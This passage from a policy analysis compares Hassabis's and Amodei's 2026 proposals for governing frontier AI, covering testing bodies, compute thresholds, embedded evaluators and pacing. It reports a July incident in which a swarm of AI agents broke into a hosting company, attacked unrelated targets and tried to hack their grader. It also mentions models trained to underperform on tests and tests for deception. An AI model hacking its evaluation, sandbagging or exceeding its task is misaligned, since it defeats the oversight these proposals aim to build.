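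In an interview just before Davos, Hassabis had come closer to treating compute as a way to slow AI development. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reported that shortages of high-bandwidth memory, the component that feeds data to AI chips, were slowing the industry down. "Look, it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," Hassabis said. A shortage has an advantage over an agreement because it slows every developer without requiring them to trust one another. A compute cap would aim for the same effect deliberately, but Hassabis was talking about a fortunate accident. He expected some other component to run short after memory, and he did not suggest that governments should prolong the shortages.

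### What a CERN for AGI would do with chips

If Hassabis got his laboratory and the leading companies moved their largest training runs into it, its governing council would own the data centres. The council would not need a compute threshold to decide which runs deserved attention, because its own staff would have to apply for the chips. It would not need inspectors either, because its engineers would run the machines. If a project began to look dangerous, the council could reassign that project's chips. Ownership would provide all five parts of the yardstick: the measurement, the measurer, the access, the consequence and the power to impose it.

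This would be far stronger than anything an outside inspector could do, but it would apply only inside the laboratory. A company or country that stayed out would keep its chips and could go on training. For the laboratory to be the only place where anyone took the final steps to AGI, its members would have to ban large training runs everywhere else. That would require a compute cap on all outsiders, enforced by tracking chips or inspecting data centres. Without the ban, a CERN for AGI would be one more competitor in the race. Hassabis may have meant his IAEA-like monitor to fill this gap, but it would struggle to do so without powers over compute.

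Concentrating the chips in one institution would also give thieves a single target, and no rival project could correct its leaders' mistakes. The members would fight over who controlled the results. CERN's rule of one vote per country suits particle physics, but the United States and China would be unlikely to accept it for a technology that each regards as vital to its security.

Pooling computing power internationally would also be difficult in practice because companies already own the chips. Perrigo observed that only a few technology giants have the computing power needed to create AGI, and that this gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit. Hassabis runs a laboratory inside Google and cannot hand the company's data centres to an international project. Google also needs them to serve its users and train new models, and Hassabis told Albergotti that the company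 now had to balance the two. A pool would therefore have to take machines away from paid products or buy its own.

Hassabis draws none of these conclusions in the statements described here. He talks about gathering the best minds in one place, but physicists went to CERN largely because the accelerators were there. In AI, the equivalent would be a very large data centre, and whoever ran it would decide what the best minds could work on. Hassabis's descriptions also do not include the merger that Altman included in the "Demis plan".

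### A version with a budget

Juijn, Pataki and colleagues estimated the cost of such a laboratory in *CERN for AI*, a 2024 plan for the European Union written on behalf of the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They proposed a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, with a detailed estimate of €31.5 billion. The budget would buy about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips, which they thought would make the institution competitive with the leading companies by 2026.

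| Item | Cost over three years | How Juijn and colleagues reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at about €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | mark-ups of 28% and 15% on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | about €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
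| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, with the chips 80% in use |
| Other operations | €1 billion | maintenance and governance |

More than three-quarters of the money goes on hardware and the buildings that house it. On the stated assumptions, the energy bill should be nearer €0.9 billion and the connections nearer €5.6 billion, but the differences cancel out and the total does not change.

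Under the plan, all the staff would work near one another in a single hub, while the chips would sit on one to five campuses with fast connections between them. The plan warns against giving every member state a share of the machines, because chips that train a model together must exchange data at high speed. Managers would divide the compute among three to ten research programmes. The institution would own its chips, since renting from foreign cloud companies would leave Europe dependent on them. If the research failed, the institution could rent out the chips and recover much of the cost.

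This much hardware would make the existing compute thresholds meaningless inside the laboratory. Nvidia rates each superchip at about 5 quadrillion FLOP per second, so 200,000 of them could in principle perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in less than three hours. The institution's managers would have to look at each programme's aims instead.

Yet the 200,000 superchips would be a small part of the world's supply. Juijn and colleagues noted that Google had ordered at least 400,000 of them, besides millions of chips of its own design. The planned 470 megawatts is less than a twentieth of the 10 gigawatts that Infobae attributes to OpenAI's Stargate programme. An institution of this size could control its own research, but not anyone else's. The proposal has the more modest aim of giving Europe "a seat at the table" by pursuing promising approaches to trustworthy AI that American companies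 neglect.

Hassabis's version would be harder to achieve because it is meant to replace the race to build AGI. It would need many more chips than the European plan, a promise from the companies to stop competing, and a way to enforce that promise. He has not published an estimate of how many chips it would need or a draft of the promise.

### The framework of July 2026

In June 2026, Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and asked for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep up, in a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The export order against Anthropic gave him an opening that month, because the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models without any established procedure. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* quotes him calling the episode "a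 bit of a wake-up call". He had already spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials on a plan.

Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on X on 14 July, and the text is also on a Substack page under his name. In it, he proposed that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, under federal oversight. Most of the money would probably come from the industry, and the body would need enough to hire first-rate experts and pay for the compute to run tests on a large scale.

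According to the text, the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Only the Axios article adds that independent members would form a majority and include winners of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. Someone drafting the body's statutes would have to settle which version applies, because a board with a company majority could weaken any test the companies disliked.

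Under Hassabis's plan, the body would develop the tests and work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on those that touch national security. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas. Testers could look for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions in AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. They could also check that a model writes out its reasoning in words people can read. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and drop those that had become too easy. The laboratories would help write the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to answer them.

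Initially, laboratories would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could comply by handing over its model a week before launch. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that the US government was already pressing developers to submit models a month before release, so the arrangement would not be entirely new.

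Once the tests had proved reliable, "formalisation could quickly follow", and a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Exclusion from that market is the only penalty in the framework, and a serious one for a company that earns much of its revenue there. But Hassabis does not name the law that would create the penalty or the agency that would apply it. A standards body for AI would need a law like the one that makes FINRA membership compulsory, and the framework leaves that to the last step.

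Hassabis's proposal therefore does fairly well on the five-part yardstick when applied to releases. He says what the body would measure, who would measure it, how the testers would get access to the models and what would happen to a model that failed, but he doesn't give the body the authority to keep that model off the market. He also leaves out anything that happens before release. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months, and the body would have no right to examine it until the company wanted to sell it. California's law at least makes large developers report on internal use.

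### How a model becomes "frontier-class"

A model would qualify as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the standards body would choose and regularly update. Any organisation with such a model would be a "Frontier Lab". Hassabis would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems against intruders, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research.

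The definition sets a capability threshold and does not use training compute. The word "compute" appears once in the text, in the sentence about the body's own testing, and the text never mentions chips or data centres. The framework includes no compute trigger or cap and no chip tracking, and it does not suggest that a laboratory might lose its chips.

Hassabis's proposal exempts non-frontier models, and mentions start-ups and academia as likely sources of them. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* (2026) reported this as an exemption for start-ups and academics, but a start-up whose model reached the scores would count as a Frontier Lab like any other. This is sensible, since a small team with a clever algorithm could produce something dangerous on a modest budget. The rules also don't depend on a company's revenue, unlike the laws in California and New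 York.

The definition is weak because a benchmark score, unlike an estimate of training compute, is available only once the model exists, and then usually because the developer chooses to publish it. A company could avoid the rules by withholding its scores or training the model to do badly on the chosen tests. Hassabis's answer is that companies will want the label. He told Axios that being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That is probably true of companies competing for customers and investors, but other companies are more likely to hide what their models can do.

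Hassabis's framework would apply to open models as well as closed ones. He warned Axios that within 18 months open models might carry biological and nuclear capabilities beyond any government's control. Testing before release is especially valuable for these models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. For the same reason, his provision that laboratories help fix critical faults discovered after release would be of little use for open models.

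### Coordinating a slowdown

The framework also goes well beyond testing. If the situation became serious enough, the arrangements could be "ratcheted up", and the body could even coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. The Next Web's headline described this as "the power to hit pause", but the text is weaker than that, because coordinating a slowdown requires the laboratories' cooperation. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) discussed the idea alongside "Plan A", a blueprint by influential researchers for international coordination to delay superintelligence.

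American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, so laboratories that slowed down together might be taken to court. A body under federal supervision could give them some protection if Congress wrote it into law.

Otherwise the proposal is a single clause. Hassabis does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, what evidence they would need, or whether the laboratories would stop training, stop releasing or do both more slowly. He also gives the body no means of checking that the laboratories had slowed down. Tests before release would not reveal a laboratory that secretly kept training after promising to stop, because it would have no reason to submit the new model. The body would need to know how the laboratory was using its chips. A promise not to start any training run above a certain size would be the easiest kind to verify, and Altman had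 suggested something similar in 2023.

The Next Web doubted whether a body funded by the laboratories could ever tell them to stop. The danger is real, but a reliable levy set by law would reduce it, as would the independent majority that Hassabis described to Axios. Neither measure would give the body the information it lacks, and even a wholly independent board could not coordinate a slowdown without being able to observe it.

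### The case for starting small

Governments worry about AI because a model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The best argument for Hassabis's framework is that testers can examine those abilities directly instead of inferring them from training compute. The quarterly updates would also let the body avoid the European Union's difficulty in keeping its compute threshold current.

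A body of this kind can also begin quickly, since it needs no treaty and, while participation is voluntary, no new law. Hassabis told Axios he was thinking in terms of months and ideally wanted it running before the end of the year. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that within a day the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan, though Elon Musk of xAI called it only "a good starting point for discussions". The leading laboratories have since begun founding a body of their own. An international laboratory, however, would take years to negotiate and build, and Hassabis expects AGI within a few years.

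Experience with testing might also make stricter rules possible later. After a year of examining frontier models, officials would know much better which abilities to worry about, and the companies would be used to handing their models over. Hassabis presents the American body as a starting point for shared international standards.

By contrast, Hassabis has never explained how his more ambitious ideas would work. He has talked about a CERN-like institution since 2023 but has not published a budget, named its members or said where its chips would come from. He supported a pause only if the whole world agreed to it, and he offered no way to obtain or verify that agreement. The framework, by far his most detailed proposal, does not mention CERN or the IAEA.

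Hassabis could fairly reply that detailed plans are a waste of effort while governments refuse to cooperate, and that a testing body is what he can get. This is a good defence of leaving out the laboratory, but a weaker one for the slowdown, which he did include and which the body would have to organise at short notice if the danger grew. From its first day, the body could prepare by asking each Frontier Lab to report its planned training runs and the compute it expected to use. The companies already keep those figures, and European and American law requires some of them to calculate the totals.

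## Amodei: national testing, a democratic coalition and pacing

Amodei started with American law, whereas Altman started in 2023 with an international authority and Hassabis with a scientific panel for the whole world. Under Amodei's plans, the United States would first regulate its own companies, then coordinate with other democracies, and finally reach agreements with China. In the United States, a compute threshold would determine which models must pass tests. A coalition of democracies would share chips among its members and withhold them from its adversaries.

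### Chips and transparency, 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023 Amodei testified to the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman ten weeks earlier. He wanted the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment and chips to the models stored on companies' servers. He also wanted powerful new models to be tested and audited both during development and before release, and public money for research into measuring what models can do. He compared future AI models to cars and aeroplanes, which are very useful but can kill people if designed badly. He warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

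Anthropic then spent more than two years supporting milder laws. Amodei explained why in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. In 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or might itself behave dangerously, but it did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, a problem Anthropic had met several times with its own voluntary safety rules. Amodei thought a fixed list of requirements for future models would very likely put 95% of the effort into items that turned out to matter very little. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, for the same reason. The company instead backed transparency laws, including the later ones in California, New York and Illinois.

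Waiting for evidence made those laws easier to defend, but it also left governments behind the technology. Amodei himself estimated in June 2026 that their first moves towards stronger rules were at least a year behind.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026, Amodei still preferred limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". If companies in democratic countries agreed to stop, he argued, authoritarian governments would carry on and nobody could make them stop. But democracies could deny those governments chips and chipmaking equipment, he wrote, and use part of the resulting few years' lead to build AI more carefully. Ordinary laws and industry standards could then deal with competition among their own companies. This reasoning was behind his remark at Davos that without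 chip sales to China the race would be between himself and Hassabis.

### Compulsory tests at home

By June Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He was convinced by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he wrote had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI systems acting on their own soon after. President Trump had already issued an executive order that gave the government a larger role. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the government to go further and make testing mandatory.

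Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. He would confine this power to the four areas and add safeguards against political favouritism. The tester could be a government agency like the FAA, his main model. It could also be one of several private organisations that the government would authorise and inspect, an arrangement he calls "regulatory markets".

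The essay gives no figure for the threshold, but the legislative framework Anthropic published with it does. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is the same as the European Union's and a tenth of California's. The spending test would cover a well-funded lab that has nothing to sell yet, which the revenue tests in California and New York would miss.

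Since tens of models were about to pass 10^25 FLOP in 2026, the two financial tests would probably be the main factor in which companies the rules cover. A company that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on research would be exempt even if its model used several times the threshold compute. Anthropic wants officials to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability, because it expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall.

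A developer covered by the rules would have to publish a safety framework, report on its risks at least every six months, and report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days. Within six months of the law taking effect, it would also have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. The Decoder reports that Anthropic would add a system for rating and assigning evaluators, because companies might otherwise choose the most lenient one. Anthropic's framework also includes civil penalties for false statements, protection for whistleblowers, and security requirements for model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model.

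Of the three executives' plans for regulating companies, Amodei's comes closest to covering all five parts of the yardstick. It specifies who the evaluators would be and what they would measure, gives them a legal right to test, and lets the government block a model that fails. It also guards better than the FAA's system against the weakness that the Boeing 737 MAX exposed, because the evaluators would not be the developer's employees.

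The June version has the same main gap as Hassabis's framework. The power to block applies to a model's deployment, and if that means release to customers, a company could still use a dangerous model internally to build the next one. Amodei closed the gap in November, at least on paper.

He also left room for stricter rules. A time might come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems looked less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and threatened humanity as a whole. Governments might then need measures more aggressive than tests, but he did not describe any. His one example of such a danger was severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack. He thought designing those measures in 2026 was as premature as designing compulsory tests would have been in 2024.

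But he also wanted governments to lay the foundations for a faster response. Those foundations seem to require a chip registry, which would probably take years to build and which he does not ask for in the essay.

### The coalition's terms on chips

The last main part of the June essay is about other countries. Amodei objects to treating AI as a matter of trade policy aimed at spreading American technology as widely as possible. He expects AI to affect the balance of power at least as much as nuclear weapons did. He says a country without powerful AI, or three years behind in it, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

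He therefore wants the democracies to form a global coalition. Its members would freely share chips and the equipment for making them, and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules so that companies could follow compatible standards in every member country. They would also defend one another, including by ensuring that the coalition produces enough drones, cyberdefences and compute for classified work. Every member would have to reject the use of AI for mass repression.

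Amodei would begin with democracies that already agree and then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the standards. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. He hopes the whole world will eventually join as membership becomes increasingly attractive and staying out increasingly disadvantageous. If some countries stayed out, the coalition would still leave the democracies in a stronger position.

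Amodei's coalition would therefore offer chips as a reward for joining. This is a larger inducement than the access to finished AI systems that Altman offered in July. It is closer to the fund for computing capacity he suggested in 2024, except that the coalition would also withhold chips from countries that refused to join.

The reward would be most valuable to countries that want large data centres but make no advanced chips. Countries that control the supply chain would contribute more while gaining less from it. The coalition could not control ASML's lithography machines without the Dutch government, for example, so the Netherlands would have a great deal of bargaining power over the coalition's terms. Amodei partly addresses this by backing bills in Congress. The MATCH Act would press allied governments to adopt limits on chipmaking equipment similar to American ones, and the AI OVERWATCH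 Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei had added the Chip Security Act by November. The act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. It is meant to catch smugglers, and would not show an overseer what American developers do with the chips in their own data centres.

The essay does not say who would decide whether a country had met the coalition's standards, or whether a member that ignored the safety rules would lose its supply of chips. The members would remain fully sovereign, so the United States would probably decide in practice, since it already licenses exports of the best chips. Some governments may hesitate to depend on American decisions, especially after the June order that made Anthropic withdraw two of its models. Withholding chips would also be an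 imperfect penalty, because the coalition could refuse a country new chips but could not switch off the ones it already had.

### Three steps towards a slower frontier

In September Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

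He also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so developers would have learned little from extra time with them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought that if a slowdown gave developers even a year or two more before models reached critical levels of capability, they could use the time to reduce the risk greatly.

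His plan does not stop the training of new models. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing access close to an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training methods as well as finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
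3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators at once and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. He cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Companies can admit evaluators without waiting for a law or treaty. Evaluators inside a company could also see whether it had kept a promise about training, which Hassabis's testers could not.

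The agreement among companies is harder because it faces the same antitrust obstacle as Hassabis's coordinated slowdown. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on limits to progress. Hassabis does not ask for one in his framework. Until laws are passed, Amodei wants companies to set standards together voluntarily, with the embedded evaluators checking that everyone follows them.

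He described four increasingly ambitious levels of coordination with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. Next would come compulsory tests of powerful models before release, then a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and finally a full pause, which he considered unlikely because it would be hard to verify. The United States has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

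Meanwhile, he would keep denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He would also stop them from cheaply copying American models through unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

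The speed limit is the weakest part of this plan. Amodei models it on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas from outside "a data centre training its successor" looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. It adds that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them reliably. According to the same article, Amodei conceded that a developer might get around limits on inputs, which include compute. But a limit on the rate of self-improvement would need a measurement that does not yet exist and that the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust. Embedded evaluators could perhaps provide that measurement in an American company. China would have to admit foreigners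 to its own laboratories on similar terms, or find some other way to satisfy Washington.

### Five principles for an American law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, returned to national law and outlined a bill. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that it would apply only to frontier companies and would rest on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as at its release.
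2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them, under an arrangement like banking supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build the next.
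5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a compute cap.

The power to block is much wider than in June, since regulators could now stop a training run or forbid a company to use its own model. None of the executives' other proposals gives a government so much control over what happens before release. Altman's November limits on superintelligence, which OpenAI published hours later, give governments no specific role, according to Diario TI. Amodei's outline is vaguer than theirs on capability thresholds, however. A federal agency would choose them, and the essay proposes no values. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

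Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He opposes any reduction in companies' liability for harm, so a careless company could still be sued even if it had obeyed the law. In Mowshowitz's account, Amodei considers neither self-regulation nor liability sufficient on its own. He wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and drugs, because one company that broke them could endanger everyone.

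Some doubt that Anthropic's lobbying matches these principles. Diario TI relays a TechCrunch report that a draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. It also cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who argued that the company lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its chief executive writes. The June framework accepted that federal law could replace state laws if it was at least as strict, so the company's position may have changed more than once in six months. The text of a bill that Anthropic supports in Congress would be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

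Critics also attacked the plan itself. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports his view and that of experts who think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, though it acknowledges that the plan is more detailed and has clearer limits than those of other large companies. From the opposite side, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favouritism, but a power to stop training runs would need stronger safeguards than a power to block releases.

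### The waiting period

The speed limit is the most original of the five principles. Amodei distinguished between using AI to assist with research, which companies already do, and full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He called full recursive self-improvement dangerous for any company to attempt. He wrote that current models cannot do it but may be able to in the near future.

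The rule would apply once a company had trained a model much more capable than its earlier ones. For the next 60 to 90 days, the company could use that model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. The wait would give people time to study the new model before it influenced the design of its successor, and an agency with the right expertise could extend it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei, reports that he compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Control rods absorb neutrons, so operators can hold the chain reaction steady without shutting the reactor down.

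With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most four rounds a year in which one model helps to build a better one. With a 60-day wait, it could complete six. The real number would be lower because training also takes time. A rule like this has little effect while each generation takes a year, but a large effect if the cycle shrinks to a few weeks, which is when Amodei expects people to lose track of what is happening. The rule does not require a new unit of capability to measure the speed of progress, although someone must still judge when a model is "much more capable".

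The wait in Amodei's rule would limit the number of rounds, but not how much compute a company uses in each round or how much it gains. A company with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments between waits, and it could use older models to help with them throughout. His capability thresholds would therefore have to catch any very large advance made in a single round.

A court would need more exact definitions. Companies often continue to train a model after they have begun to use it, so the law would have to say when the waiting period begins. It would also have to separate safety work from other research. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its systems, and much of that code presumably serves both purposes. Only someone with access to a company's internal records could tell whether it was using the new model for prohibited work,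 and the embedded evaluators would be the obvious people to check. Neither Diario TI nor Common Dreams mentions a penalty for violating the waiting period, although a regulator with the power to block training runs could block the company's next one.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model only for safety and alignment research. By the same arithmetic, this allows up to 26 rounds a year, which is hardly a limit. Amodei admits this is much less than he proposes for the law. The policy may at least show whether a company can keep a new model out of one part of its work.

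He presents this and his company's other measures as experiments, and does not promise to keep them permanently. The most expensive is a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the next model, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, and he may extend it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and built restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal.

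Accounts differ on how large he considers it. Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, while Diario TI understood him as admitting that it was small. Investors did not seem alarmed. Michael Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news.

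### Why national law comes first

The best reason for starting with national rules, as Amodei proposes, is that national governments can already compel companies to obey. Congress, the courts and the export authorities have power over the most advanced American developers. An international agency would have to obtain such powers from states that may not want to give them up. Altman's July forum has this difficulty, because it would set standards but could not punish anyone. In Amodei's plan, the government that wrote the rules could also block a model, and other countries could then adopt rules that evaluators had already tried out.

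Each step also does some good even if the next one fails. Embedded evaluators are useful in one company even if the others refuse to admit them, and an American law would cover several of the leading developers without a treaty. A plan that begins with worldwide agreement does nothing until everyone has agreed, which was the problem with Hassabis's support for a pause. After a year or two inside companies, evaluators would also know much more about what could realistically be verified under an agreement with China.

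A domestic law also places requirements on American companies first. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways of restraining China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. In September he had been more wary of slowing down, and The Indian Express summarised him as saying that American companies should not do so on their own if Chinese laboratories were free to continue. The two positions are compatible if the slowdown uses up only part of the lead.

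The size of the lead makes that difficult. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In September he had hoped for an extra year or two to make AI safer. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or the lead grew. National law alone cannot produce the time he wants, so he treats chip controls as part of pacing. Anthropic makes the same connection in its scenarios for 2028, attributing the democracies' lead in compute to their own innovation and American export controls. If the controls failed to widen the lead, he would have to choose between a much shorter slowdown and an early agreement with Beijing.

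His timetable is also inconsistent. In June Amodei wrote that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if progress continued at its current rate for another year or two. Yet in September he suggested that the United States widen its lead for three to five years to make room for negotiating limits. On those dates, the most important negotiations would take place after the systems they were meant to control existed. He can answer that the narrow agreements could start immediately, and that in the meantime a domestic speed limit would slow the American developers that are furthest ahead. But the speed limit with China would need verification methods that take years to develop, so the two governments would have to begin work on them now, long before either was ready to sign.

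### Against a pause

Amodei still rejects a pause. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the benefits are very large. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

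Only the first of these depends on what other countries do. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects that he would not. Hassabis answered roughly the same question with "I think so" at Davos. If the benefits and the prospect of safe development are reason enough to continue, then even a perfectly verified worldwide pause would be a mistake, and Amodei's remarks about China are secondary. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei does not explain why he is confident that AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would notice if it could not. The promise to stop is hard to assess without knowing what evidence would trigger it.

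The argument that a pause is infeasible is stronger, because a government that secretly continued developing AI could gain a decisive advantage and Amodei knows of no reliable way to catch it. But the supply chain he wants the democracies to lock down could provide some of the enforcement that a pause lacks. If the coalition controlled nearly all the advanced chips, it could supply them only to countries that let inspectors monitor their largest data centres. Amodei offers chips in return for joining the coalition, but does not suggest offering them to China in return for inspections. Such an offer would still not cover the chips China already has or makes for itself, and he could fairly say that the remaining uncertainty is too great to bet a country's security on.

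## Should compute be a trigger or a limit

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that a compute threshold should decide which models must undergo testing. In November he rejected compute as the way to decide how far companies may go. The two positions are consistent, because compute can be good enough for choosing which models to test and still be a poor reason to forbid them. Hassabis uses compute for neither purpose. OpenAI's 2023 phrase "capability (or resources like compute)" treated capability and compute as interchangeable, but most of the evidence since then contradicts that.

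### The case for a trigger

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, when there is no model to test. An overseer can then compare the estimate with the company's chip purchases and electricity use.

Amodei's November outline relies on a trigger like compute more than he acknowledges. It would require companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin to train it. At that point, a law can identify a frontier model only by its inputs, such as compute or money. His capability thresholds cannot apply until training produces something to test, although developers can test intermediate versions during the run.

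Mistakes with a trigger also do fairly little harm, since the developer of a harmless model only has to do some unnecessary testing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal article that Heim co-wrote, calls compute thresholds imperfect but among the best options available for identifying models that may be high-risk. It recommends using them to prompt further scrutiny and having a way to update them.

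People still argue about the threshold. In October the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thinks the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, similarly complains that today's frontier models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, but gives no source for that figure.

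Sacks would be right if compute were the only test, but Anthropic's June framework also included revenue and spending conditions, which few start-ups would meet. If the October draft dropped those conditions, his objection is strong.

A trigger does more harm when it misses a dangerous model. Such a model might be small and trained only on biological data, or trained with little compute on a larger model's answers. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether there is any point at which more compute changes a model's risks. She concluded that the thresholds then in use were short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her argument is strong against relying on compute alone, but weaker against using it to choose which models to test first, provided that officials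 can also designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission can.

### The case for a cap

A compute trigger is only as effective as the tests that follow it. A model with a dangerous ability will pass if testers overlook that ability or don't think to look for it. A compute cap limits the danger without anyone having to identify it, which is one reason some draft treaties on superintelligence cap training FLOP.

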